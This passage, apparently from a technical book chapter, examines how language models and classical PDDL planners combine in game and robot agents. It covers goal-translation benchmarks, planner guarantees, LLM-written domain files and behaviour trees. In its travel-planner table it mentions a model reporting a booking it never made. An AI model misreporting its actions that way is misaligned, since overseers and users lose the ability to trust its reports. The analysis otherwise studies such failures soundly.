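A model that writes PDDL could directly express the goal of moving the bottle by requiring the bottle to be in some location away from the car. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early agent of this type, used GPT-4 to write the whole problem file, including the objects and initial state as well as the goal. A person wrote the domain file, and Fast Downward searched for a plan.

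In one case, GPT-4 had to describe a stack of five blocks. It got the goal right, but made up a fact called "empty" and forgot to state that the bottom block was on the table. After seeing one worked example from the same domain, it wrote a file that the planner could solve. Liu and colleagues tested the method on twenty tasks in each of seven domains. Without a worked example, it solved none of them. With one, it found plans for every task in two domains, 85 to 90% in three others, 20% in a construction domain and none in a floor-painting domain.

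Most failures came from faulty problem files. In the floor-painting domain, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, which made the tasks unsolvable. An agent in a simulation avoids this kind of error if it reads the objects and the initial state from the simulation, as the firefighter agent does. The model then has to translate only the goal.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, measured how well models do this smaller task. They work at Filuta AI and are interested in automated video game testing, where one domain file can serve hundreds of tests and the game supplies the initial state, but someone has to write a new goal for every test.

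Employees of the company wrote 90 goals in ordinary language for eight domains. More than half came from people who had never worked with PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. Four domains came from planning competitions: planetary rovers, bartending, woodworking and parking. The other four resembled video games: two real-time strategy games, a first-person shooter and a city-building adventure. The domains included numbers, such as amounts of ammunition, as well as ordinary facts.

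Half of the goals had no correct translation. The shooter domain can express "Eliminate bot b1" but not "jump ten times" or "hide under a staircase". In the strategy games, a model could translate "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" but not "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay". One request for five tanks was deliberately ambiguous, since "tank" could mean more than one type of unit.

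The researchers gave each model the domain file, the names and types of the objects, and the goal in ordinary language. The model had to reply either with a PDDL goal and nothing else, or with a statement that the goal couldn't be expressed and a short explanation. Balyo and colleagues arrived at this prompt after making three changes:

- **Shorter input.** An earlier prompt contained the whole problem file, and accuracy fell when the file described a large initial state. They replaced it with the list of objects.
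- **Reasons to refuse.** The models often wrote goals for requests that had no correct translation. The new prompt listed possible reasons for refusing, such as a missing fact, a missing object or an ambiguous request.
- **Simple goals.** Some answers were long, convoluted and wrong. The new prompt asked for as few expressions as necessary.

Balyo and colleagues found all three changes helpful but reported no before-and-after figures. The first has a drawback for agents like the firefighter. Without the initial state, a model can't translate "put out the fire nearest to Peter", because it has no information about where Peter or the fires are.

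An expert in PDDL judged every translation that didn't exactly match a reference answer. When a request had no correct translation, any refusal counted as correct, and nobody checked the explanation. The six models answered 92 to 96% of the requests correctly. Average response times ranged from 1.6 seconds for GPT-4.1 to 15.8 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The published percentages make it possible to recover the number of errors, because with 90 goals only one whole number fits each rounded percentage. The last column below contains the errors that remain after subtracting the published categories:

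| Model | Correct | Errors | Translated the untranslatable | Refused a valid goal | Invalid syntax | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 33 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

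In the five remaining errors, the model must have written well-formed PDDL with the wrong meaning for a translatable request. Adding the 18 goals it wrote for untranslatable requests gives 23 well-formed but wrong goals, about 70% of all errors. A syntax check would have caught only one of the 33 errors. The nine refusals do little harm, since the tester sees them and can rephrase the request. The planner would reject any of the 23 goals that used a fact the domain file didn't declare, but Balyo and colleagues don't report how many did.

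For example, a model might leave out the time limit when asked to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes. The resulting goal is valid and achievable, so the planner will accept it. The goal could then count as met after 40 minutes.

The error rate also depends on what users ask for. The six models wrote about 278 well-formed goals, of which about 8% were wrong. For translatable requests alone, 5 of 260 were wrong, or about 2%. An agent should therefore receive far fewer wrong goals if its users know what its domain contains than if they have to guess.

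The test was easier than ordinary use in one respect. Fifteen of the 45 translatable goals came from the competition domains, and most of these named every object and required property, as in "Park car_05 at curb_5". The ranking of the models means little, because the best and worst differed by only three answers and each model answered every request only once. All six models date from 2025, and Johnson and colleagues list 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for both Gemini models. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect translator would have to ask which tanks the tester meant.

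### Goals that the user leaves unsaid

People also leave out things they take for granted. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to pay by credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot achieves the stated goal by paying immediately from the current account, which leaves the customer overdrawn.

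Their definition of this problem uses the planning terms introduced earlier. Let G be the stated goal, G* the user's true goal and γ(I, π) the state that a sequence of actions π produces from the initial state I. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence π exists for which

γ(I, π) ⊇ G but γ(I, π) ⊉ G*

The agent can do everything the user asked for and still miss something the user wanted. The goal "Get Peter out of the car" is misaligned if the user also wants him in the safe zone, because a plan could satisfy it and leave him on the ground beside the fire.

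Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 test problems in five standard planning domains. In each problem, the simulated user had a goal of two to six facts and some false beliefs about the initial state, and the robot knew only part of the goal. The researchers showed a language model the user's version of the task, the robot's version and the plan the user expected. The model had to name every fact in the user's true goal.

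None of the models asked a question on its own, but the prompts requested an answer directly, which gave them little reason to. Many runs with two of the four models didn't finish, so the main results come from the other two, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B. With the better of two prompts, Gemma identified the exact goal in 4 to 31% of problems and Qwen in 12 to 52%, depending on the domain.

In a second experiment, the prompt told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the true goal played the user. With otherwise identical wording, Gemma's success in a block-stacking domain rose from 13% to 42%. Qwen's success fell in four of the five domains, including from 52% to 37% in the rover domain. After asking questions, both models more often added facts that the user didn't want, with Qwen doing so in about 36% of its answers, up from 11%. Such additions could make the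 robot do unnecessary work or leave it with a goal that no plan reaches.

The simulated user sometimes gave false information, and it often listed the missing facts, which left the model nothing to infer. The results also come from mid-sized models, so they don't show how well the strongest ones would do. Still, they suggest that letting a model ask questions is not enough if it can't use the answers well. Sikes and Sreedharan adapted the problem from earlier work by Mechergui and Sreedharan, in which a planner chooses the questions. That planner treats questions as actions and asks only as many as it needs to find the missing goals and achieve them.

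One advantage of predefined goals is that a programmer can build unstated requirements into them, such as the safe zone in the firefighter agent's rescue goal. A model that translates "Take Peter out of the fire" into a goal has to infer such requirements each time.

### Does the choice need a language model?

Orkin's soldiers chose their goals by comparing fixed priorities, without any language model. A developer can make such numbers depend on the situation. Koog's *GOAP agents* describes goals with a target condition and a value function, which computes what the goal is worth. For the bystander at the car fire, the values could look like this:

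value(save Peter) = 20 if someone better qualified is present, otherwise 80

value(call the firefighters) = 60

With these values, the bystander rescues Peter only when nobody better qualified is there. The designer can adjust the numbers to make the character more cautious. Adding considerations such as thick smoke, an injured rescuer or an officer's order is harder, because each one requires another term and the designer has to decide how much it weighs against all the others.

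Embabel also offers a planner that scores actions instead of goals. According to *Choosing a Planner*, this planner subtracts each action's cost from its value and runs the available action with the highest result. This suits tasks without a fixed end point, such as reacting to new bug reports. It would suit the firefighter less, because it looks only one step ahead. Fetching an extinguisher achieves nothing by itself, so the firefighter might never do it unless the developer gave that action its own value.

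Another option is to let the planner weigh several goals at once. PDDL 3.0, an extended version of the language, lets developers mark conditions as preferences and attach a penalty to each one that the plan fails to satisfy. For the full car-fire scene, this could be:

```
(:goal (and
  (preference person (In Peter SafeZone))
  (preference fire (not (Burning Car1)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 7 (is-violated person))
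     (* 5 (is-violated fire))))
```

A plan that only saves Peter has a penalty of 5, one that only puts out the fire has a penalty of 7, and one that does both has no penalty. The planner therefore looks for a plan that does both. This removes a weakness of the list, where the model must choose one of the two goals even though a single plan could achieve both.

But it also removes much of the difference between the two firefighters. If both goals are achievable, swapping the penalties would change nothing, because the penalties don't affect which goal is achieved first. The firefighter who puts people first might fight the fire while Peter is still in the car. To prevent this, the designer could add a preference about the course of the plan, such as that the firefighter should never hold the extinguisher while Peter is inside. PDDL 3.0 allows such preferences, but someone has to think of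 them.

A language model is hardest to replace when important information arrives as ordinary language, such as a user's request or a radio message. Little of the firefighter agent's input starts as ordinary language. The sentences about the scene are generated from formal relations, and code could compute priorities directly from those relations. Only the personality text needs interpretation, and it doesn't change during an exercise. A language model could therefore turn each text into a set of priorities once, and the designer could check them before the exercise begins. The character would no longer depart from its instructions at random moments, but it would lose the model's ability to respond sensibly to circumstances that the priorities don't cover.

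## What does the planner guarantee, and which errors get past it?

Given a goal, the planner guarantees that the agent can carry out any plan the planner returns and that the plan will reach the goal, provided the domain model and the initial state are correct. How useful this guarantee is depends on how often both conditions hold.

### Why the guarantee holds

"Right" covers three assumptions:

- The facts in the problem file are the facts that hold in the world when the plan begins.
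- Whenever an action's preconditions hold, the agent can take the action, and the world then changes exactly as the listed effects describe.
- Nothing else changes those facts while the agent carries out the plan.

Let s₀ be the initial state and sᵢ the state that the planner computes after the first i actions. The proof shows by induction on i that the world is in state sᵢ after the agent has taken i actions.

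The claim holds for i = 0 by the first assumption. Suppose it holds for some i. The planner added the next action, aᵢ₊₁, only because PRE(aᵢ₊₁) ⊆ sᵢ, so the action's preconditions also hold in the world and the agent can take it. Taking it turns sᵢ into γ(sᵢ, aᵢ₊₁), which is the planner's sᵢ₊₁. Since nothing interferes, the claim also holds for i + 1. After the last action, the world is therefore in sₙ, which satisfies the goal because otherwise the planner would not have returned the plan.

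Whether a plan works depends only on the actions in it and the states it passes through, so a mistake in the definition of "heal" can't spoil a plan for putting out a fire if the plan doesn't use that action. The answer "no plan exists" depends on every action in the domain model, so leaving out a single useful action can make it wrong. If a precondition is stricter than necessary, the planner misses some plans, but the ones it finds still work. If a precondition is too lax or missing, the planner can return a plan that fails.

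*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states similar conditions for any search: the agent must know the starting state, the result of each action and how to recognise a goal state. Its household agent explores to find the objects it needs, while a language model translates the instruction into goal conditions and writes Python functions for the preconditions and effects of actions. With a GPT model, the agent completed 71 to 85% of its simulated tasks, depending on the test set. Even an exact search can return a wrong plan if the language model has written the rules or goals incorrectly.

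### What the guarantee excludes

An agent that follows a planner's plan never reaches for a hose that isn't in the scene, because grounding creates actions only for the listed objects. It never sprays a fire with empty hands, because the planner checks every precondition. It also can't mistake an incomplete plan for a complete one, because the planner stops only at a state that satisfies the goal, whereas a language model can end a faulty plan by claiming that the fire is out.

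These are hallucinations in the sense of outputs that are made up or infeasible. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use the word more broadly. They study the recovery of computer networks after an attack and call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task:

E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

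Here Tₜ is the time remaining at stage t if all later choices are the best possible. Shutting down a component unrelated to the attack counts as a hallucinated action, even though an operator can easily do it. A firefighter's walk past the extinguisher and back would also count as one.

A planner excludes such detours only if it returns a shortest plan. Each step of a shortest plan brings the agent one step closer to the goal, because a shorter route from any point along it would have made the whole plan shorter. Fast Downward's faster configurations return the first plan they find, which may contain detours. Even a shortest plan may not advance the real task if the goal is wrong.

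Hammar and colleagues assume that no formal model of the task exists, so they need another way to catch bad actions. Their language model proposes several actions and predicts the remaining recovery time after each one. If the predictions differ widely, the system rejects all the proposals, tries the most promising one in a simulated copy of the network, and adds the result to the prompt. Recovery took up to 30% less time than with 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

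This method guarantees a limit on the share of hallucinated choices that get through. The designer collects past cases in which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action and uses their agreement scores to set the threshold. With 99 such cases and a tolerated rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. At most 10% of new hallucinated choices then get through, if they come from the same distribution as the past cases. The guarantee doesn't limit how many good actions the system rejects. A planner's guarantee has no such error rate, but it requires a correct domain model, which nobody has for most network attacks.

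### Poor goals and incomplete goals

The planner searches for a plan in the same way whether the goal is good or bad, so it can't correct the firefighter who is supposed to put fires first but decides to rescue Peter. A larger language model or a stricter personality text may make such choices rarer. Fixed priorities would rule them out but make the agent less flexible.

A goal can also be sensible but incomplete. For example, the model might pick "Put out Fire1" while Peter is still in the car. The planner's goal is then that the car is not burning, so the firefighter fetches the extinguisher and puts out the fire. The plan succeeds even though it leaves Peter in a car full of smoke.

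The agent's loop may correct this, because the agent records the end of the fire as a new memory and the model chooses again. But if the programmer's test for "Peter is in danger" checks only for a fire, the goal of rescuing him disappears from the list when the fire is out. Models that write their own goals can also leave things out. Even the most accurate model in the test by Balyo and colleagues got 4% of the requests wrong, counting errors of every kind.

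One remedy is to add standing requirements to every goal, for example that nobody is inside a damaged car. Someone has to think of each requirement, and each one can make the goal harder to reach. If Peter's door is jammed and the firefighter has no way to open it, no plan can both get Peter out and put out the fire. The planner then returns no plan, and the firefighter leaves the fire burning as well. Writing the requirements as PDDL 3.0 preferences avoids this, because a plan may violate a preference and take a penalty.

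### Goals that no plan reaches

If someone has driven off with the only extinguisher, the firefighter can't put out the fire. The General Goals module should list only achievable goals, but in Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir's description, the existence of a fire called Fire1 is enough to put "Put out Fire1" on the list. If the model picks that goal, the planner finds no plan. This is better than having the firefighter try to spray the car without an extinguisher, but it leaves the character with no action to take. Since nothing in the scene has changed, no new memory forms, so the published loop doesn't prompt the model to choose again, and the firefighter could stand beside the car until something else happens.

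The agent could test every candidate goal with the planner and show the model only those that have a plan. In a small scene this adds little time, because Fast Downward answers almost instantly while the language model takes half a second. But a scene with twenty people and ten fires could require up to 52 searches after every relevant change. Testing the goals first also means that a plan is ready as soon as the model chooses one, and that the prompt can state how many steps each option would take.

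To save computation, the agent can plan only for the goal that the model picks. If the planner finds no plan, the agent removes that goal from the list and asks the model again. Each failed goal adds a model call, so this version suits scenes in which most listed goals are achievable.

Both remedies rely on the planner to recognise an impossible goal, which can take far longer than finding a plan. One plan is enough to prove that a goal is achievable, but to prove that it is impossible, the planner has to rule out every possible sequence of actions. A heuristic that leads quickly to a solution doesn't help with that.

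Many cases are still easy. If the problem file has no extinguisher, grounding produces no action for taking one. Then no action can make "the firefighter has an extinguisher" true, so "put out the fire" never becomes applicable and nothing can remove the fact that the car is burning. A planner can establish this without search by collecting all the facts that could become true if actions never deleted any.

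The shortcut fails when the agent can use something up. Suppose there are ten fires and nine extinguishers, each good for one fire. Any single fire can be put out, and a test that ignores deleted facts never notices that the extinguishers run out, so the goal of putting out all ten looks achievable. A person sees at once that nine is less than ten. A search that treats every fire and every extinguisher as different has to consider each combination of k fires out and k extinguishers used:

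Σₖ C(10, k) · C(9, k) = C(19, 9) = 92,378

This count leaves out the firefighter's position. With twenty fires and nineteen extinguishers, the number rises to about 69 billion. Some planners detect that the extinguishers are interchangeable and avoid most of this work, but no known method is fast for every task.

In practice, agents therefore stop the search after a time limit, but running out of time does not show whether a plan exists. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) allows each search one minute and 4 GB of memory. If Fast Downward proves the task unsolvable, the program reports details such as how many facts are reachable and which actions have impossible preconditions. If the search runs out of time or memory, the program reports only that. An agent should also distinguish these cases, because it can drop a goal that has no plan until the scene changes but may want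 to return to one whose search took too long.

### Wrong facts about the scene

If the planner's state is outdated, for example because a second firefighter has already taken the extinguisher, the first or the third assumption of the proof fails. Checking each step and replanning is an easy remedy in a simulation that supplies the current facts. A robot has to look for the extinguisher with its cameras, which takes time and can go wrong.

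An invented fact, such as an extinguisher at L1, usually leads to a plan that fails when the agent tries it. A missing fact usually leads to no plan, because the planner treats whatever the problem file omits as false. *DUPLEX* (2026) describes the problem of missing facts in a system where a language model extracts the facts from text and an ordinary script writes the PDDL. The script guarantees correct syntax, but if the model omits a fact that the text only implies, the planner reports a solvable task as unsolvable.

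In the burning-car scene, the most misleading fact to leave out of the initial state would be that the car is burning. The initial state would then already satisfy the goal, so the planner would correctly return an empty plan, and the agent would stop while the car was still burning. Checking preconditions can't catch this error, because an empty plan has no actions to check.

### Wrong preconditions and failed actions

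Suppose the domain model doesn't state that putting out a fire requires an extinguisher. The shortest plan is a single step, "put out the fire", which fails. Replanning, the usual remedy, doesn't help, because the same domain model and facts produce the same plan. An agent without a limit on retries could keep trying that plan indefinitely.

The designer can catch such mistakes by running plans in a simulation before relying on the model, and the agent can record which actions fail even when their preconditions hold. After two or three failures, it could block the action for a while and look for another plan. Blocking would rule out some good plans, since an action may fail by chance even if its definition is correct.

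Bad luck becomes common when an action is a call to a language model. A bystander's "call the firefighters" action might start a phone conversation in which a model speaks for the bystander. The planner treats this as one action with one effect, that the firefighters know about the fire, but the model might give them the wrong street.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, built a travel planner of this kind. Fast Downward decides the order in which to book flights, hotels and taxis, and a language model, Gemma4-31B, makes each booking. It also has information that the domain model lacks, such as the traveller's budget. They distinguish several ways in which a booking goes wrong:

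| Failure | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No booking | The model reports a booking it never made | Try again |
| Different item | The planned hotel is too expensive, so the model books another | Keep the booking and plan the remaining steps again |
| Times that don't fit | The taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. although check-in is at 3 p.m. | Cancel the last booking and plan again |

Retrying works well if the program detects the failure. If each of four actions succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds without retries 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Allowing one retry per action raises this to 99%. But if a failed action is reported as successful, the program doesn't retry it, and the planner continues from an incorrect state.

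In the travel planner, another model call works out which facts each booking has changed, so the record of the current state also depends on a language model. Daneshi and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and report no success rates. The system can't yet handle cases where none of the alternatives fits the budget, which would require undoing earlier bookings.

### Who writes the domain model?

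The planner guarantees that a plan is correct only relative to a domain model, which someone has to write. Writing it by hand, as for the firefighter agent, is manageable for a few actions. For larger domains, researchers have tried using language models to write it too. The planner then guarantees that a plan fits the language model's description of the world, which may be inaccurate.

*Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest approach, giving Gemini 2.0 Flash one attempt to write both the domain and the problem for each of 2,270 tasks from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks in ordinary language. A program could read 33% of the answers, 20% had valid syntax, and the planner found a plan for 18%. Most failures occurred because the answer didn't follow the requested template, so these figures are weak evidence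 of how well the model understood the tasks.

The 18% is not a success rate either. Puerta-Merino and colleagues point out that a planner can find a plan for a generated model that describes a different task from the intended one, and that neither the parser nor the planner can detect this. A difference between the generated model and a correct domain file doesn't prove an error, because the same task can have several correct descriptions. They consider detecting such errors automatically an open problem.

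Laule and colleagues came closer to an answer by running each of PDDLCoder's plans in a separate simulation that its language model never had access to. The model writes both files, and can check their syntax, call the planner and revise its work for up to 50 rounds. The 106 test problems came from four domains: lifts, satellites, the Tower of Hanoi, and a robot arm that sorts rings onto pegs. The last column below gives the share of the planner's plans that failed in the simulation.

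| Language model | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked | Failed plans as a share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 | 82% |

The planner was sound, but even with the best model almost one plan in eleven didn't work, and with Qwen most didn't. A few of these failures may have come from a later step, in which another model call translated each plan into the simulation's notation. When Laule and colleagues tested that step on correct plans, 98.1% still worked afterwards.

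A typical mistake was to let the robot arm move a ring that lay underneath another one. The description doesn't explicitly forbid this, so if the PDDL lacks the precondition, the planner can return a plan that includes such a move. PDDLCoder therefore has a language model read each plan, without seeing the PDDL, and look for steps that make no sense. Without this check, the number of failed plans rose from 9 to 28. The check also makes the system produce 2.2 times as much text.

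*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models to write and repair both files. One model reads the error messages and chooses which specialised prompt to run next, such as one for syntax or one for forgotten constraints. With GPT-5.4, this method solved every tested task in three PlanBench domains and 90% in a fourth. When GPT-5.4 wrote the plans itself, it solved between 7 and 49%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the planner. In the floor-painting domain, where GPT-4 and LLM+P had solved nothing even with a hand-written domain file, the method solved 44% with GPT-4o and 69% with GPT-5-mini.

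A language model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each final plan was correct. When it judged the same results three times, the measured success rates for the fourth PlanBench domain differed by up to ten percentage points.

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) made this approach cheaper by training a small model to choose the next repair. The cost of these decisions fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. The loop ends when a validator accepts the plan, but the validator checks the plan against the domain and problem files that the language models have just written.

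Repairs can therefore hide the correct answer that no plan exists. One of the specialised prompts proposes initial facts that the description might have left out. Suppose the description of the car fire correctly lists no extinguisher. The planner finds no plan, the program treats this as an error, and a repair adds an extinguisher at L2. The planner then returns the familiar four-step plan, the validator accepts it, and the loop ends. Mangannavar and colleagues don't report such a case, but the stopping rule wouldn't prevent it. A safer program would let a model change the domain file but take the objects and facts from the simulation.

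Repairing a faulty domain file is a smaller task than writing one. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses twelve domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. In a repaired domain, certain plans must work and others must fail at a given step.

In the car fire example, suppose the preconditions for putting out the fire omit the extinguisher. A negative test would check that "put out the fire" fails as the first action. Adding the precondition "the extinguisher is at the fire" would pass this test, because the extinguisher starts at L2. But it would also break the four-step plan, in which the firefighter is holding the extinguisher when putting out the fire. Using that plan as a positive test would therefore rule out this incorrect repair.

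The best language model, GLM 5.2, found repairs that closely matched the original files, with an F₁ score of 0.87. F₁ combines the share of proposed repairs that are correct with the share of needed repairs that the model found. A conventional algorithm scored only 0.49 because it looks for the smallest set of changes that passes the tests and ignores what the names of actions and facts mean. However, the algorithm's repairs pass every test by design, while GLM 5.2's passed an average of 82%. The best result for any model was 92%, from DeepSeek V4 Pro when it could read the tests. In one domain, the repairs from both settings passed only 6% of the tests.

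The domains are public, so the models may have memorized some of the original files. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend having a language model suggest likely repairs and an algorithm ensure that they pass the tests. This would still miss errors that no test covers.

### Slips that a planner rejects and slips that it accepts

People make mistakes in PDDL too. The listings in the firefighter paper contain several:

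| Printed | Problem |
|---|---|
| `(In Car l1)` and `(In Extinguisher l2)` | `Car` and `Extinguisher` are types. The objects are called `c1` and `e1`. |
| `FirefighetHas` and `FirefighterHas` | The file declares one spelling and the action uses the other. |
| `e1 - Extingusher` | The domain file declares no type with this spelling. |
| `:parameters (?e - Extinguisher ?l - Location` | The closing parenthesis is missing. |

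The agent builds its planning problems in Python, so these are probably only printing errors. A strict parser would reject all of them before the search begins, because each breaks a rule of the notation or uses a name that the files don't declare.

A more tolerant program might accept `Car` as the name of another object. The car c1 and the extinguisher e1 would then have no location, so the firefighter couldn't take the extinguisher, and the planner would report that the task has no solution. The designer would at least see that something was wrong, although the message wouldn't identify the typing error as the cause.

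Now suppose the file contains `(In e1 l1)` instead of `(In e1 l2)`. Every name is declared, so the planner accepts the file and returns a two-step plan in which the firefighter takes the extinguisher and puts out the fire. A validator confirms the plan because it uses the same file. The mistake appears only when the firefighter tries to pick up the extinguisher, which is at the other end of the street. More thorough software checks of the file wouldn't find the mistake, because the file is a valid description of a different street.

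### Can constraints in the domain model make an agent safe?

Some people hope to use this guarantee to limit what an agent can do. If a planner never breaks the rules of its domain model, a designer could impose hard limits by writing safety rules into that model, even when nobody fully understands the agent's language model.

This works for some rules, and the proof is another induction. If a condition such as "the bystander is not next to a burning car" holds in the initial state, and no applicable action can make it false, then it holds after every step of every plan. This argument doesn't depend on the goal, so even if the language model misread the scene or someone manipulated its prompt, the planner wouldn't produce a plan that sends the bystander to the car.

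A precondition would therefore keep the bystander out of danger more reliably than a strictly worded personality text. The bystander's version of "go to" could require that the destination is safe or that nobody better qualified is present. "Save Peter" might then stay on the list without being achievable, so the agent would also have to test its goals with the planner. An overly strict rule, such as one that forbids everyone from ever approaching a burning car, would prevent anyone from saving Peter.

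A rule for the planner can refer only to facts in the domain model. The designer therefore has to break "Do not harm anyone" down into conditions such as who is injured and which actions cause injuries, and the planner allows anything the designer leaves out. For example, lifting an accident victim with an injured spine can make the injury worse. The firefighter domain has no facts about spines, so a plan that carries Peter to the safe zone would count as harmless even if his spine were injured.

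Preconditions also can't prevent harm that comes from an agent's failure to act. "Do nothing" is one of the five kinds of goal, and a firefighter who chooses it while Peter is in the burning car breaks no rule of the domain model. Nor does one who keeps switching between two goals and achieves neither.

Ordinary code could close this gap by removing every other goal from the list whenever someone is in danger. The rescue would then no longer depend on the model's judgement, but the two firefighters with different priorities would behave alike in that situation, because the code would determine the goal. A designer can guarantee which goal the agent pursues only to the extent that the language model doesn't pick it.

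The limits are even weaker if language models do more than choose the goal. A model that writes the domain file can leave out a safety rule by mistake. A model that supplies the current facts can list the car as empty when it isn't, and the planner will then plan as if it were. And if an action is itself a model call, the rules control only whether the call takes place. The travel planner's domain model can require a hotel booking before a taxi booking, but it can't control the price that the booking model accepts. The designer would have to limit spending in the payment system.

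## How does the design compare with behaviour trees?

Game developers have long used behaviour trees to specify a character's every decision in advance, without a language model or a planner. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of conditions and actions that a program runs through repeatedly to decide what the character should do now. Neufeld, Mostaghim and Brand wrote in *A Hybrid Approach to Planning and Execution in Dynamic Environments* (2018) that most video games still used behaviour trees. Many robots use them too. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir offer their agent as an alternative.

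### How a behaviour tree runs

The program sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree towards its leaves. Martens, Butler and Osborn (2018), in *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees*, note that some games do this once or more in every time step. Each node that receives the tick returns Success, Failure or Running. A leaf is either a condition, which checks a fact, or an action, which returns Running while the character is still busy with it. The other nodes determine which of their children receive the tick:

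- A **sequence** ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that fails. It succeeds if all of them succeed.
- A **selector** ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that succeeds. It fails if all of them fail.

Both also stop at a child that returns Running and pass this result upwards. A small tree for the burning car could look like this:

```
Selector
  Condition: the car is not burning
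  Sequence
    Selector
      Condition: the firefighter has the extinguisher
      Sequence
        Action: go to the extinguisher
        Action: take the extinguisher
    Action: go to the car
    Action: put out the fire
```

At the first tick the car is burning, so the top condition fails and the tick moves on to the sequence. The firefighter has no extinguisher, so the tick reaches "go to the extinguisher", which starts the walk and returns Running. Later ticks follow the same path until the firefighter arrives and takes the extinguisher. The condition "the firefighter has the extinguisher" then succeeds, and the tick moves to "go to the car" and finally to "put out the fire".

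The firefighter takes the same four steps as in the planner's plan, but here the tree's designer worked out their order. The tree doesn't record what each action changes. Neufeld and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to, because it checks the actual situation at every tick instead of predicting it. A planner's domain file, by contrast, lists the requirements and effects of each action but not the order in which to take them.

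The tree responds quickly because it constantly checks its conditions. If a colleague puts out the fire during the walk, the top condition succeeds at the next tick and the firefighter stops. If the firefighter drops the extinguisher on the way back, the tick returns to the branch for fetching it.

Finite-state machines, an older technique than behaviour trees, consist of a set of behaviours, called states, and the events that switch a character from one to another. For example, a guard patrols until he sees the player, then follows him. Five states can have up to 20 switches between them and ten can have up to 90, so large machines become hard to maintain. Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, note that state machines usually need more states and switches than a tree to react equally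 well. However, they do no work between events, whereas a tree keeps ticking.

### Adding a locked door and a key

Suppose the extinguisher's room, L2, is locked and the key is at L3. The planner's domain file then requires seven changes:

- one new type of object, the key
- three new kinds of fact: a room is locked, a key opens a room, and a place is in front of a room
- one new precondition for walking somewhere, that the destination isn't locked
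- two new actions, taking a key and unlocking a room

In the notation of the earlier examples, unlocking would look like this:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - Key ?front ?room - Location)
  :precondition (and (FirefighterHas ?k)
                     (FirefighterIn ?front)
                     (InFrontOf ?front ?room)
                     (Opens ?k ?room)
                     (Locked ?room))
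  :effect (not (Locked ?room)))
```

The problem file gains three objects (the key, its location and the place in front of the door) and four facts about them. Nobody has to specify when to fetch the key. The planner finds an eight-step plan: go to L3, take the key, go to the door, unlock it, enter L2, take the extinguisher, go to L1 and put out the fire.

The author of the tree has to insert a new branch before "go to the extinguisher":

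```
Selector
  Condition: the room is unlocked
  Sequence
    Selector
      Condition: the firefighter has the key
      Sequence
        Action: go to the key
        Action: take the key
    Action: go to the door
    Action: unlock the door
```

These ten nodes double the size of the tree. With either technique, a programmer also has to write the code that makes the character turn the key. For this one door, the tree takes no more work than the domain file, and perhaps less. The planner's advantage appears when the scene changes again:

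| Further change | Domain file | Behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|
| Another goal requires an item from the locked room | No change | The same ten nodes in front of another walk |
| The key is inside a second locked room | No change | Ten more nodes inside the first ten |
| The firefighter can break a window instead | One action and one kind of fact | A new branch, which the author has to rank against using the key |

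A good author would avoid most of the copying by writing one reusable branch for "go somewhere, unlocking the door if necessary". Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir count such branches among the strengths of behaviour trees. But fetching a key also means going somewhere, so this branch would have to contain itself. If the key to room A were in room B and the key to room B in room A, the tick would keep re-entering the branch without ever reaching an action. A planner discards states it has already visited and would report that no plan exists.

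Whether breaking the window is quicker than using the key depends on where the key is. A planner that looks for the shortest plan compares the two routes in each scene, whereas someone writing a behaviour tree has to decide in advance which route the tree tries first, or add conditions that approximate the comparison.

### The case against trees and its weak points

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir accept that behaviour trees are easier to extend than state machines, but object that a developer must still define the entire decision process in advance. They consider this tedious, error-prone and nearly impossible to do for every situation. They add that today's trees are so large that developers struggle to navigate them, which causes errors in situations nobody considered.

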